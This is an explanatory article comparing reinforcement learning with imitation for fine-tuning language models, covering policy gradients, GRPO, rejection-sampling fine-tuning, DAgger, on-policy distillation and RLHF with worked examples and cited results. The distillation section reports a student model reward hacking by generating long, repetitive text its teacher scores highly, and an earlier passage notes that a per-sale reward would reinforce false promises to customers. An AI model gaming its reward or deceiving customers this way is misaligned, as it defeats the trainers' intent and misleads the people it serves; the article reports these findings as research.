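# Reinforcement learning versus imitation in fine-tuning language model agents

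## Two ways to fine-tune a language model

A language model is a program that gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), given the text so far. Pretraining on a very large body of text makes it fluent. Fine-tuning is a second, much shorter round of training that fits the model to a task, and it has two main kinds. In supervised imitation, also called supervised fine-tuning (SFT) or behaviour cloning, the model learns to reproduce demonstrations, which are solutions or conversations written by people or other models. In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. Researchers disagree about how much reinforcement learning adds. Some think good demonstrations are enough, others think a model needs rewards for its own attempts, and a third group thinks long tasks also require estimates of future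 reward.

Suppose a model is being trained on the problem of counting the whole numbers from 1 to 100 that are divisible by 3 but not by 5. A demonstration might read, "There are 33 multiples of 3, and six of them are also multiples of 5, so the answer is 27." Imitation requires someone to supply this worked solution, and it raises the probability of each token in the text, the filler words as much as the arithmetic. Reinforcement learning requires only the final answer, 27. The model writes several solutions, a verifier (here a program that compares final answers) scores each one 1 or 0, and training favours whatever reasoning led to a 1.

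In a recorded sales conversation, a customer with a bad back writes to a mattress shop. The salesperson asks about sleeping position and budget, recommends a mattress and closes the sale in the fifth reply. Imitation trains the model to copy all five replies, including any clumsy ones. Under reinforcement learning, the model talks to real or simulated customers and receives one score at the end of each conversation, 1 for a sale and 0 for no sale. This score, called an outcome reward, doesn't show which reply won or lost the customer. Working that out is the problem of credit assignment.

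### The model as a policy

Reinforcement learning theory treats a task as a decision process. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2025) list its parts in *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*: a state, an action, a transition rule that produces the next state, a reward, and a horizon, which is the number of decisions in one attempt. A policy is a rule that gives a probability to each action in each state. A language model is already a policy, but the designer must still choose what counts as one action.

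An action is usually one token. The state is then the prompt plus everything the model has written so far, and the next state is always that text plus the new token. An action can also be one turn, which is a complete reply. The state is then the whole conversation up to the customer's latest message, and the next state depends on what the customer writes back. A 60-token solution to the counting problem has a horizon of 60 in tokens and 1 in turns. Five sales replies of 40 tokens each have a horizon of 200 in tokens and 5 in turns.

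Zhou, Zanette and colleagues (2024), in *ArCHer*, put the token-level process inside the turn-level one. In their example, a shopping agent's turn-level action is a whole search command for a black queen-sized bed, and each token of the command is an action in the inner process. The agent receives a reward of 1 if it buys the right item. Token-level learning is slow over a long conversation, because the final reward has to be propagated back through every token. On one of their tasks, a token-level method that learns values took more than ten days to converge, while imitating the successful conversations took less than one. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Turn-PPO*, raise another objection to token-level learning. Within a reply the state grows by one token at a time, but between replies it jumps by an entire message, and they argue that this mixture makes future reward harder to predict.

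In conversations, the agent also can't see part of the state, such as the customer's real budget. *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the example of a text game in which the agent types "go south" and reads that it is in front of a garden, but can't see the rest of the game's world. The game acts only on complete commands, so the reward for a turn is assigned to its last token. In many such tasks only the final turn can receive a reward, so *SAPO* (2026) models an episode as a finite series of turns with an outcome reward on completion.

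### Imitation loss and policy gradient

Write θ for the model's weights, x for a prompt, y for a complete response and π(y | x) for the probability that the model gives to that response. The imitation loss, in the form that Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning*, give it, is

L(θ) = −E[ log π(y | x) ], with (x, y) from the demonstrations.

The probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum with one term per token, and the loss falls whenever the model gives more probability to the demonstration's next token. No reward appears anywhere. Reinforcement learning maximises the expected reward instead:

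J(θ) = E[ r(x, y) ], with x from the prompts and y from the model itself.

The change that matters most is in the source of y. The demonstrations stay fixed while the model changes, whereas its own attempts change with it. For a single prompt, J is the sum of π(y | x) r(x, y) over all possible responses, and its gradient (the direction in which to move the weights) takes three lines:

∇J = Σ r(x, y) ∇π(y | x)

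= Σ π(y | x) r(x, y) ∇log π(y | x)

= E[ r(x, y) ∇log π(y | x) ], with y from the model.

The second line uses the identity ∇π = π ∇log π. The third expresses the weighted sum as an average over the model's own attempts, which a trainer can estimate by sampling some of them. This average is the policy gradient, and the simplest algorithm built on it, REINFORCE, dates from 1992. Estimating the gradient doesn't require differentiating the verifier, so the verifier can be any program that returns a number.

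Suppose the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Wrong attempts then contribute nothing to the average, and each right one contributes ∇log π(y | x). This is the imitation gradient with the model's own correct answers as the demonstrations. *Think, Prune, Train, Improve* (2025) makes a similar argument that fine-tuning on correct self-generated answers can be regarded as an implicit form of reinforcement learning. The match is exact only for the first step, because after that the weights have changed and the stored answers come from a slightly older model.

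Jiang and colleagues also reduce imitation to reinforcement learning. Imitation of a fixed demonstration equals a policy gradient whose reward is 1/π(y | x) when the model reproduces the demonstration exactly and 0 otherwise. Training with this reward is impractical because a model would almost never produce a given 60-token solution word for word. But the formula shows that imitation implicitly gives a larger reward to demonstrations the model was less likely to write.

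### From copying to values

*DeepSeekMath* (2024), which describes a language model for mathematics from the Chinese company DeepSeek, puts the whole range of fine-tuning methods into one formula. Each method multiplies the gradient of every token's log-probability (∇log π) by a weight and averages over some source of text, so the methods differ only in the source and the weight.

| Method | Source of the training text | Weight on a token |
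|---|---|---|
| SFT | People or another model | 1 |
| One-round RFT | The starting model, sampled once | 1 if the attempt is right, 0 if wrong |
| Iterated RFT | The latest model, sampled again each round | 1 if the attempt is right, 0 if wrong |
| Policy gradient with negative weights | The current model, sampled throughout training | Positive for better attempts, negative for worse ones |
| Value-based methods | The current model or stored attempts | An estimate of how good this particular action was |

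Rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT) is also called filtered behaviour cloning. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes it as sampling new responses, filtering them, and fine-tuning on the best ones with the same loss as ordinary instruction tuning. (Zhang and colleagues use "RFT" for "reinforcement fine-tuning", a much wider category.) One-round RFT samples only once, while iterated RFT samples again from the improved model so it can learn from successes that the starting model rarely produced.

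Negative weights are the first step on the scale that imitation cannot copy, and they are safe only under certain conditions. Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025) explain why in *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE*. When the model generates new answers during training, a bad answer that has become improbable stops appearing, so training stops pushing its probability down. In a stored dataset, the same bad answer comes back on every pass. Its log-probability has no lower limit, so the objective improves without bound as the probability goes to zero, and eventually the model breaks down. Imitating successes avoids this failure because a probability cannot rise above 1. Le Roux and colleagues address the problem by shrinking the weight on a stored failure as the current model becomes less likely to produce it.

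### GRPO on four attempts

A policy gradient that uses raw rewards is noisy. Subtracting a baseline from each reward, a number that does not depend on the attempt being scored, reduces the noise and leaves the expected gradient unchanged. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* introduced, computes its baseline from the rewards of other attempts at the same prompt.

Let the model try the counting problem four times. Each complete attempt is a rollout. One rollout ends in 27. Another forgets the condition about 5 and answers 33, a third subtracts all twenty multiples of 5 and gets 13, and the last miscounts the overlap and gets 26. The rewards are 1, 0, 0, 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of √3/4, or about 0.433. GRPO's advantage for a rollout is its reward minus the mean, divided by the standard deviation:

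right answer: (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ +1.73

each wrong answer: (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ −0.58

Every token in a rollout receives that rollout's number. RFT would give the four rollouts weights of 1, 0, 0 and 0. It trains the model to copy the solution that reached 27 and discards the rest, so it never pushes the model away from subtracting all twenty multiples of 5.

However, GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same advantage. The rollout that answered 13 may contain a correct count of the multiples of 3, but those tokens get −0.58 along with the faulty ones. Comparing rollouts within the group partly corrects this. The four advantages add up to zero, so if all four rollouts have the same length and open with the same sentence, that sentence gets no net push. A correct step that occurs only in a failed rollout is still penalized.

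Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, proved that for right-or-wrong rewards the GRPO update (leaving out its usual clipping and penalty terms) is the average gradient of the right rollouts minus the average gradient of the wrong ones, with the difference multiplied by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. With k right answers out of G, that multiplier is √(k(G − k))/G, which is 0.43 in the example and 0.5 for an even split. It is zero when the rollouts are all right or all wrong, so such a group produces no update.

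Such groups are common. A model that solves a problem a quarter of the time will produce four identical scores in about 32% of groups. On Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with recorded success rates, Bay and Yearick put the share at 44% for groups of eight. *DAPO* (2025), a variant of GRPO, discards these groups and keeps sampling until mixed groups fill the batch. This takes many samples when prompts are very easy or very hard. A prompt with a 10% success rate needs about ten samples on average to produce both a success and a failure, according to a formula in *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025). Another variant, Dr. GRPO, keeps every group but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. This leaves +0.75 and −0.25 in the example and gives less relative weight to very easy and very hard problems.

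RFT also learns nothing from a group of four failures, but it copies all four samples when they succeed, even on a problem the model has already mastered. Its training set therefore fills up with samples from easy problems. *Is it RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, 2026) drew 192 samples for each of 100 counting problems, about a third of which were hard for the model. Only 595 of the 7,961 correct samples that RFT kept came from the hard problems.

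### Values and the origin of the data

GRPO scores an attempt as a whole. Scoring a single reply requires predictions of what will follow it. In the standard definitions, given by Zhou and colleagues, Q(s, a) is the expected reward from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. V(s) is the average of Q over the actions that the policy might take in that state. The advantage is the difference, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s).

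Suppose that at its second reply in the mattress shop, the model asks about budget half the time and quotes a price the other half. If asking leads to a sale in 45% of cases and quoting in 15%, then V is 0.30, and the advantages are +0.15 for asking and −0.15 for quoting. Both advantages can be calculated before the outcome of this conversation is known.

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older method than GRPO, trains a second model to predict V alongside the policy. In the turn-level version by Li and colleagues, the simplest estimate of a reply's advantage is the predicted value after the customer's response minus the predicted value before the reply. If the predicted value rises from 0.30 to 0.45, the reply's advantage is +0.15. For the last reply, the estimate is the actual reward minus the prediction. *DeepSeekMath* dropped the value model because it is typically about as large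 as the policy, and because a reward that comes only at the last token makes it hard to train predictions that are accurate at every token. GRPO's group mean is in effect an estimate of V at the prompt only. Other methods learn Q from recorded conversations, which reduces the interaction needed but depends more on accurate estimates.

Two distinctions about data apply to all these methods. Training is online if it collects new attempts as it goes and offline if it works from a fixed set. Data are on-policy if they come from the current version of the model and off-policy if they come from anything else, such as an older version, another model or a person. Online training is often on-policy, but *ArCHer* is online and off-policy at the turn level, because it keeps collecting new conversations but also trains its value estimates on all the earlier ones. Strict on-policy training requires new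 samples after every update, as *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Yao and colleagues, 2025) points out. Most systems take several updates per batch. To correct for the model's drift from the version that produced the samples, they multiply each term by the ratio of new to old probability and limit that ratio's effect. Imitation can also use on-policy data. In on-policy distillation, a student model learns to match a teacher's token probabilities on the student's own rollouts.

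### What a fair comparison has to match

A finding that reinforcement learning beat imitation can reflect any of these differences, or several at once. A fair comparison uses the same starting model, prompts, verifier and number of rollouts for both methods. The number of rollouts matters because a method with twice as many has twice as many chances to find a rare success. Tuning effort and the limit on answer length are easier to overlook. Chaudhry gave RFT a search over 27 training runs and GRPO a single standard recipe, so that poor tuning of RFT could not explain a win for GRPO. Both methods had a limit of 4,352 tokens, which worked against GRPO because its models wrote longer answers and hit the limit more often.

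The gap between RFT and GRPO can depend on where the training data comes from. Xiong and colleagues sampled from the current model in every iteration, with prompts from a pool of about 860,000 maths problems. A refined iterated RFT averaged 56.1% on three benchmarks, and GRPO averaged 56.3%. Chaudhry's RFT sampled only once, from the starting model, on at most 100 prompts, and GRPO led by 8.4 to 10.9 points. Three rounds of resampling reduced the 10.9-point gap by 3.2 points, which is not much more than the 2.3 points a test score could shift on a different machine. The settings also differ in other ways, but "RFT" evidently covers procedures of quite different strength.

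The effect of learning from failures is harder to isolate. In Chaudhry's experiment, the gap that remained after resampling could have come from GRPO's negative weights, but GRPO also refreshed its data 300 times instead of three and used a higher learning rate and more rollouts. A clean test would set the negative weights to zero and keep everything else fixed, including the sampling schedule.

There is no single measure of compute on which to match the two methods. On Chaudhry's easy problems, both started from 19,200 rollouts. RFT trained on its successful rollouts several times, using 47.2 million tokens over 6,920 steps, while GRPO trained on every rollout once, using 12.4 million tokens over 300 steps. Matching the training tokens would have required fewer passes for RFT or more rollouts for GRPO.

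## The case for imitation

Supporters of imitation argue that a demonstration gives the model more to learn from than a reward does. A 60-token solution to the counting problem provides 60 targets, one per token, while an outcome reward of 0 or 1 carries at most one bit of information about the whole attempt. Demonstrations also help on problems the model never solves. GRPO gives it nothing to learn from on these, but the model can still imitate someone else's worked solution.

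Imitation is also stable and takes relatively little computation. The demonstrations exist before training starts, so the model doesn't have to generate text during training, and the same examples can be used in many runs. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) add in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that imitation removes the need for exploration, the search for behaviour that earns a reward. They also note that people can often show good behaviour more easily than they can define a reward for it. In the mattress shop, a good salesperson can supply good conversations, whereas a reward of 1 per sale also reinforces false promises that lead to sales. In some experiments, imitation has matched reinforcement learning on unfamiliar tasks.

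### Compounding error

The classic objection to imitation dates from 2010, when Stéphane Ross and Andrew Bagnell analysed what happens after an imitator's first mistake. During training, the model always continues text that an expert wrote, but in use it continues its own text, so one mistake can put it in a situation that no demonstration covers, where further mistakes are more likely.

Suppose a model gets 1% of steps wrong. Its chance of completing a 20-step task without a mistake is 0.99^20, or about 82%. For a 200-step task, it is about 13%. If mistakes don't affect later steps, the model gets an average of 0.2 steps wrong in a 20-step task. If the first mistake makes every later step wrong, the average rises to about 2.0, and doubling the task to 40 steps nearly quadruples it to 7.2.

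Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate the general bound. Let H be the horizon, ε the model's error rate in the states that the expert visits, and C the expected total cost, where each step costs between 0 and 1. Then

C(model) ≤ C(expert) + H²ε.

One factor of H counts the chances to make a first mistake, and the other counts the steps that this mistake can spoil. The bound is tight, because in some problems the penalty does grow as H². With a single outcome reward, an attempt can lose at most 1 in total, so the same argument gives a smaller penalty, proportional to H. Reasoning models often write thousands of tokens, so even this penalty would be severe.

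### A bound without the horizon

Foster and colleagues showed that the penalty depends on which loss the imitator minimises. The older analysis counted the steps on which the model and the expert choose different actions. SFT instead minimises the imitation loss defined earlier, also called the log loss. For an expert who always takes the same action in the same state, Foster and colleagues proved that log-loss imitation satisfies, with probability at least 1 − δ,

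J(expert) − J(model) ≤ 8R · log(2|Π|/δ) / n.

J is the expected reward, R the largest total reward an attempt can earn, n the number of demonstrations and |Π| the number of policies the model could represent. Ten times as many demonstrations make the bound ten times smaller. The horizon doesn't appear in the bound, so longer demonstrations don't weaken it.

The proof has three steps. First, the log loss adds up over tokens, so training fits the probability of entire attempts. Standard statistical results then guarantee that the model's distribution over attempts approaches the expert's at a rate of log|Π|/n. Second, the model can lose reward only on attempts where it departs from the expert at some step, and it loses at most R on each. Third, the model and the expert pass through the same states until they first disagree, so the chance of a disagreement is the same whichever of them is acting.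 This avoids the extra factor of H that the older argument introduced when it moved from the expert's states to the model's.

This is consistent with the 82% example, in which the error rate is 1% per step regardless of the task's length. The theorem limits the chance of any departure during a whole attempt. If that chance is 18% and errors are independent, the error rate is 1% per step over 20 steps but only 0.1% per step over 200.

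The result rests on several assumptions:

- The model can represent the expert's policy exactly, a condition that theorists call realizability.
- The same weights choose the action at every step. Otherwise log|Π| grows with the horizon.
- The total reward stays bounded as tasks get longer. An outcome reward meets this condition. If every step earns its own reward, R grows with H and so does the bound.
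- The demonstrations come from the expert whose performance the model has to match.

An expert who acts partly at random, as a language model does when it samples, slows learning. The shortfall then shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, but with an outcome reward it still doesn't depend on the horizon. Foster and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions about the set of policies, no method that consults the expert during training can improve on these guarantees in general.

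In experiments by Foster and colleagues, the imitator had the same architecture as the expert. Its shortfall relative to the expert did not grow with the horizon in a walking simulation or an Atari game, but it did in a small language task that involved closing brackets in the right order. They attribute the growth to the expert, which needs a more complex policy for longer strings.

### Where language models break the assumptions

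A language model uses the same weights for every token, and a maths problem has a bounded reward. The other two assumptions often fail.

A small student usually can't reproduce the output distribution of a much larger teacher. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) proved in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* that the horizon penalty then returns. If the best policy available to the student is at a squared distance of ε² from the expert's, next-token training can produce one at a squared distance of about ε²H. Every objective that sums separate losses for each token has a worst-case penalty of at least this order, even if the learner can query the expert during training. A known statistical method avoids the penalty but is impractical to compute. Experiments in *To Distill or Decide?* (2025), on tasks where the learner sees only part of the state, also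 suggest that a student's limited capacity is a more basic cause of horizon dependence than a shortage of demonstrations.

A student's limited capacity can hurt even without a long horizon. Zhang, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?*, treat a complete response as one action, so H is 1. Suppose a strong expert solves a problem directly, while the student could solve it only by trial and error. The expert's samples will rarely contain solutions the student could learn. If only one sample in a thousand does, the student needs about a thousand times as many demonstrations in the worst case.

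Their experiments test the two situations separately. In one, they trained an expert by reinforcement learning and then taught its behaviour to a copy of the model it had started from, which could therefore represent the expert. Ordinary SFT matched the expert on an arithmetic puzzle and two sets of maths problems, and on-policy distillation was neither more accurate nor faster. In the other, the demonstrations for GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, came from a much stronger model with over 95% accuracy, and SFT fell well short of its teacher.

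Imperfect demonstrations cause a different problem. In *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026) consider an expert whose action is replaced by noise with probability η at each step. To match the expert without the noise, a learner that sees only recorded attempts may need (1 − η)^−(H+2) times as many demonstrations, where H is the number of steps. With 1% noise, that factor is about 8 for 200 steps and about 24,000 for 1,000 steps. If the learner can query the same noisy expert in the states it reaches itself, the requirement grows only polynomially with H.

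Sriraman and colleagues tested this on sums of 31 numbers, with the intermediate results written out. Ordinary imitation learned fastest from a clean expert, but with 20% noise it learned nothing, even after more than a million interactions with the expert. Standard on-policy distillation also failed, even though it trains on the student's own outputs. Their own variant, in which the student always picks its most probable token when generating, reached perfect accuracy.

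The two 2026 papers disagree about whether on-policy distillation beats SFT when the teacher shares the student's architecture. Sriraman and colleagues take it as established that it does, and propose noise as the explanation. Zhang, Gai and colleagues looked for an advantage and found none. Differences in how noisy the teachers were could explain the disagreement.

### From DAgger to on-policy distillation

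Another way to address compounding error is to collect the expert's guidance in the states the learner reaches. Ross and colleagues did this with DAgger (Dataset Aggregation). The learner first imitates ordinary demonstrations. It then acts on its own, and the expert records the action they would have taken in each state. The learner trains on these corrections along with all the earlier data, and the cycle repeats. In the mattress shop, the model might quote a price too early. The salesperson would then write the best next reply, even though that situation might never occur in their own sales.

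DAgger's guarantee, up to a constant, is

C(model) ≤ C(expert) + uHε,

where ε is now the error rate in the learner's own states. The number u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over afterwards. If the expert can recover in a few steps, u is small and the cost grows with H instead of H². If a single mistake ruins the attempt, u can be as large as H, and the advantage over ordinary imitation disappears.

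Foster and colleagues accept that this kind of guidance can help, but for reasons other than the horizon. They built a two-step task in which the expert's first move is very hard to copy, but a simple second move repairs any error. DAgger solves the task after a few episodes, while offline imitation uses its demonstrations to try to learn the first move.

DAgger asks a lot of a human expert, who has to label every state in every new attempt. A language model can do this in one pass over a finished text. On-policy distillation takes advantage of this, usually with a loss called the reverse KL divergence, which Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* applies at each token:

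loss at one position = Σ π_S(v) log[ π_S(v) / π_T(v) ].

The sum runs over all possible next tokens v, and π_S and π_T are the student's and the teacher's probabilities given the text so far. The loss is zero when the two distributions agree and large when the student gives substantial probability to tokens that are very unlikely under the teacher. Training averages the loss over positions in the student's own rollouts.

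*Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (Cui, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a common way to do one training step. The student writes a response, and the teacher only computes the probability it assigns to each token in that response. Each token's advantage is the logarithm of the teacher's probability minus the logarithm of the student's. The trainer uses these advantages to make a policy-gradient update, and the updated student writes the next batch.

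In the rollout that correctly counted 33 multiples of 3 but then subtracted all twenty multiples of 5, GRPO gave the tokens "33" and "twenty" the same advantage, −0.58. If the student gave "33" a probability of 0.6 and the teacher gives it 0.9, its advantage is instead log(0.9/0.6), or about +0.41. If the student gave "twenty" a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.02, its advantage is about −3.2. The error can therefore be located from the teacher's probabilities, without a verifier checking the answer.

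The teacher's log-probability acts as an implicit reward for each token, so the task reward can be zero. LMSYS (2026), a group that develops open-source software for language models, trained a student this way to reason more briefly without losing performance. But nothing in the loss corrects the teacher when it gives high probability to bad text. The usual update also ignores how each token will affect the scores of later ones.

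On-policy distillation can take much less compute than reinforcement learning if a suitable teacher model already exists. Thinking Machines Lab replicated an earlier result from the developers of Qwen3, a family of open models, in which distillation matched reinforcement learning on reasoning benchmarks. McKay, in *Thinking Machines Claims 30x Cost Cut for Training AI Models*, reports that distillation took 1,800 GPU hours and reinforcement learning took 17,920.

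It is less clear that the improvement comes from using the student's own rollouts. In *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026) changed the source of the rollouts while keeping the rest of the training fixed. They distilled models with 8 billion parameters into models with 1 billion, on medical, scientific and arithmetic problems. The best average accuracy was 72% with the student's rollouts and 73% with the teacher's. The choice of loss mattered more. Accuracy was 71–73% in every setting with forward KL, which weights tokens by the teacher's probabilities, but ranged from 35% to 72% with reverse KL, which weights them by the student's.

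In both conditions the student trained on the teacher's full distribution over next tokens, whereas ordinary SFT uses only the token the teacher produced. Part of on-policy distillation's advantage over SFT may therefore come from these richer targets.

### How on-policy distillation fails

The teacher's guidance can get worse as a rollout gets longer. *Are Full Rollouts Necessary for On-Policy Distillation?* (2026) shows this in a simple navigation task where the teacher and the student initially head for different targets. The teacher's feedback is reliable near its own path and noisier further away. *Your Teacher Can't Help You Here* (2026) argues that the problem compounds in language models. The student doesn't improve at positions where the guidance has faded, so its uncorrected text moves the teacher further from familiar text, and the range over which the guidance is useful can shrink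 again. This would limit the length of reasoning that the student can learn.

On this account, compounding error has returned, and the teacher now struggles in unfamiliar states. *Capable Teacher, Myopic Scorer* (2026) tested this on agents, starting from late states where the untrained student and the teacher disagreed most. When the teacher took over from these states, it did better than the student in every environment. A teacher may therefore be able to finish a task from a state where its token scores are a poor guide for training.

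Extreme scores also cause trouble. When the student writes a token to which the teacher gives almost no probability, the advantage can be hugely negative. In *Scaling Reasoning Efficiently via Relaxed On-Policy Distillation*, Ko, Abdali and colleagues (2026) estimated that the 1% of tokens with the most negative advantages accounted for over 95% of the squared size of the updates early in training. Within ten steps, the typical per-token probability the student gave its own original solutions had fallen to about 40% of its starting value. Such rapid narrowing can eliminate useful lines of reasoning along with bad ones.

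In one experiment, Ko and colleagues distilled a teacher that averaged 64.5% on six maths benchmarks into a student that averaged 44.4%, and the student's average fell to 35.1%. They then limited the negative scores and, later in training, used only the tokens the student was most uncertain about. With these changes, the same student reached 47.0%.

In the most striking failure, the student model's responses become long and repetitive. Cui and colleagues reproduced this with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 teacher and a 1.7-billion-parameter student that had received only pretraining. After distillation, 99.4% of the student's responses hit the length limit and 38% were severely repetitive. Of the teacher's own responses, 2.1% hit the limit and none were severely repetitive. The training loss still converged smoothly, and the student's accuracy rose from 0.2% to 5.4%.

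The teacher's scores explain the result. When Cui and colleagues ranked the student's responses by these scores before training, overlong, repetitive responses ranked highest. Repeated text is easy to predict, which may be why a model that rarely produces it can still give it high probability. Training then made such responses more common, a form of reward hacking in which the student exploits a flaw in its reward. Excluding rollouts that reached the length limit raised average accuracy by 3.08 points. A preliminary round of SFT also reduced the problem by improving the student's initial responses.

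### DeepSeek-R1 and later comparisons

In January 2025, DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model trained largely by reinforcement learning. DeepSeek also trained two versions of a smaller model, one by imitating solutions written by R1 and the other by large-scale reinforcement learning. The version that imitated R1 did better on reasoning benchmarks. This result became a standard argument for distillation into small models.

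Ko and colleagues later compared the methods on a 1.5-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had already distilled from R1. For supervised fine-tuning and on-policy distillation, they used a 7-billion-parameter teacher that averaged 72.5%.

| Training | AIME 2024 (%) | Average of six maths benchmarks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 28.6 | 44.4 |
| GRPO | 31.8 | 47.8 |
| SFT | 33.5 | 51.5 |
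| On-policy distillation | 37.1 | 54.4 |
| On-policy distillation with Ko and colleagues' changes | 41.6 | 57.1 |

As in DeepSeek's results, distillation beat reinforcement learning on this small model, but the GRPO run was a weak baseline, with only a modest amount of training. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (Feng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports scores for JustRL, a model trained from the same starting point with a different course of reinforcement learning. JustRL improved from 28.5% to 51.3% on AIME 2024, well above every distilled model in the table. The starting scores are almost identical, so the tests are probably comparable.

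JustRL also shows that the two methods can work in sequence. DeepSeek's distillation gave the model a competent starting policy, which reinforcement learning then improved. Agent developers likewise use distillation as a warm-up before reinforcement learning.

### The need for a good teacher

Imitation needs someone or something that already behaves well. If the student is better than its teacher, imitation can make it worse. Feng and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model that scored 56.7% on AIME 2024 to imitate JustRL, which scored 51.3%. With ordinary on-policy distillation, the student's score fell to about 50%.

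Feng and colleagues rewarded the student using the weaker teacher, JustRL. The reward for each token was the difference between JustRL's log-probability and that of the same model before reinforcement learning. This transfers what reinforcement learning changed and leaves out the small model's other behavior. The 7-billion-parameter student's score rose to 63.1%. Training the student required no verifier, but someone first had to train the smaller model with rewards.

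A better teacher doesn't necessarily enable the student to solve new problems either. Cui and colleagues distilled JustRL back into the model it was trained from, and accuracy on three years of AIME problems rose from 20.9% to 37.1%, close to the teacher's 39.3%. They then sampled hundreds of answers per problem and checked the doubtful cases by hand. The original model could solve every problem the trained student could, at least once in up to 1,024 attempts. Distillation had made correct answers much more frequent but hadn't made any new problems solvable. The test covers only students and teachers with a common origin, so a teacher with different knowledge might add more.

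Many of the strong teachers in these experiments, including R1, JustRL and the experts that Zhang, Gai and colleagues trained, had learned from rewards. Once a teacher has a skill, distillation can pass it on with little compute. A developer whose model is already the best available has no stronger model to copy, and there are no demonstrations to collect for problems that people can't solve either.

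## The case for rewards: answers that are easier to check than to write

A developer with no stronger model to copy may still be able to check answers. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,633 takes some searching, but confirming that 89 × 97 = 8,633 takes one multiplication. Supporters of reinforcement learning argue that many tasks are likewise easier to check than to do, so a model can learn more from checks on its own attempts than from a fixed set of examples.

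### Why a reward model shouldn't help

The argument raises a puzzle when the checker is a model trained on recorded data. Suppose people compare pairs of summaries and say which one they prefer. An offline method trains the policy directly on these comparisons. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) first uses them to train a reward model, which scores summaries, and then trains the policy to write summaries that score well. The reward model can't hold more information about people's preferences than the comparisons did, and people don't judge the policy's new summaries. Yet RLHF, the online method, usually does better, as Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues point out in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025).

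They first proved that the two routes should tie under ideal conditions. Both routes assume that a response with a higher score is more likely to win a comparison:

P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z).

Here r is the score, and a response that scores 2 points higher than another has an 88% chance of winning the comparison. RLHF trains a separate model to predict r. The offline method uses the policy's own log-probability, log π(y | x), as the score and adjusts the policy until these scores fit the comparisons.

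The theorem requires that reward models and policies can express the same things, meaning that the available scoring functions are exactly the log-probabilities of the available policies. It also assumes perfect optimisation. The proof has two steps:

1. Both routes fit the same comparisons with the same set of scoring functions, so they find the same best fit. If the offline route ends at the policy π̂, the reward model is r̂ = log π̂.
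2. The reinforcement learning stage maximises the expected score plus the policy's entropy, a measure of how varied its responses are. The solution gives each response a probability proportional to exp(r̂). Since exp(log π̂) = π̂, this is the offline policy again.

Swamy and colleagues also showed that a model gains nothing by sampling its own responses and treating them all alike. Suppose SFT adds the model's own responses as negative examples, all with the same weight. The expected effect of these examples is proportional to

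E[ ∇log π(y | x) ] = Σ ∇π(y | x) = ∇1 = 0,

because the probabilities of all responses always sum to 1. The average update is therefore the same as in ordinary SFT. To benefit from practice, a model needs something that separates its better attempts from its worse ones.

### Explaining the gap on summaries

To test whether the tie holds in practice, Swamy and colleagues trained Pythia models, a family of open language models, to summarise forum posts. Their offline method was direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of the preferred summary in each recorded pair relative to the other. In the online version, the policy wrote 25 summaries of each post and a reward model ranked them. The best and worst then formed a new pair for DPO. The reward model and the policy started from the same SFT model, learned from the same comparisons and had almost the same architecture.

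The conference version of *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* reports how often GPT-4o, acting as the judge, preferred the model's summary to one written by a person:

| Training | 1.4 billion parameters (%) | 2.8 billion parameters (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 26.2 | 30.5 |
| Offline DPO | 49.7 | 54.9 |
| Offline DPO, two passes over the data | 52.2 | not reported |
| Online DPO, starting from SFT | 56.1 | 60.8 |
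| Online DPO, starting from offline DPO | 59.3 | 59.4 |

With the same starting model and number of updates, online DPO beat offline DPO by about 6 points at both sizes. The policy wrote its summaries only once, before online training began, so a single round of new samples was enough to produce the gap. Every run used the DPO loss, so the experiment doesn't test a policy-gradient method such as GRPO. It also doesn't show how well SFT on better demonstrations would do, because it compares two ways of learning from preferences.

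Swamy and colleagues considered several explanations for the gap and found problems with each:

- New samples might carry extra information. But the reward model that labels them learned from the same comparisons, so it has no new human judgements to add.
- Online training might keep the policy closer to its starting point. But every run used the same penalty for moving away, and the gap remained.
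- Extra samples might make a good policy easier to find. But nearly tripling the number of prompts for online training barely changed the win rate.
- Reward models might make better use of varied data. But online training still improved on the offline result when all the comparisons came from one policy.
- Reward models might judge unfamiliar summaries better than a policy's own log-probabilities do. They did, but they were also more accurate on familiar ones, and this explanation doesn't account for that.

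### The generation-verification gap

The remaining explanation is that good summaries are easier to recognise than to write. Researchers call this the generation-verification gap. In a maze, for example, a checker only needs to learn that a good route reaches the exit without crossing a wall, while a policy has to learn the right direction at every junction.

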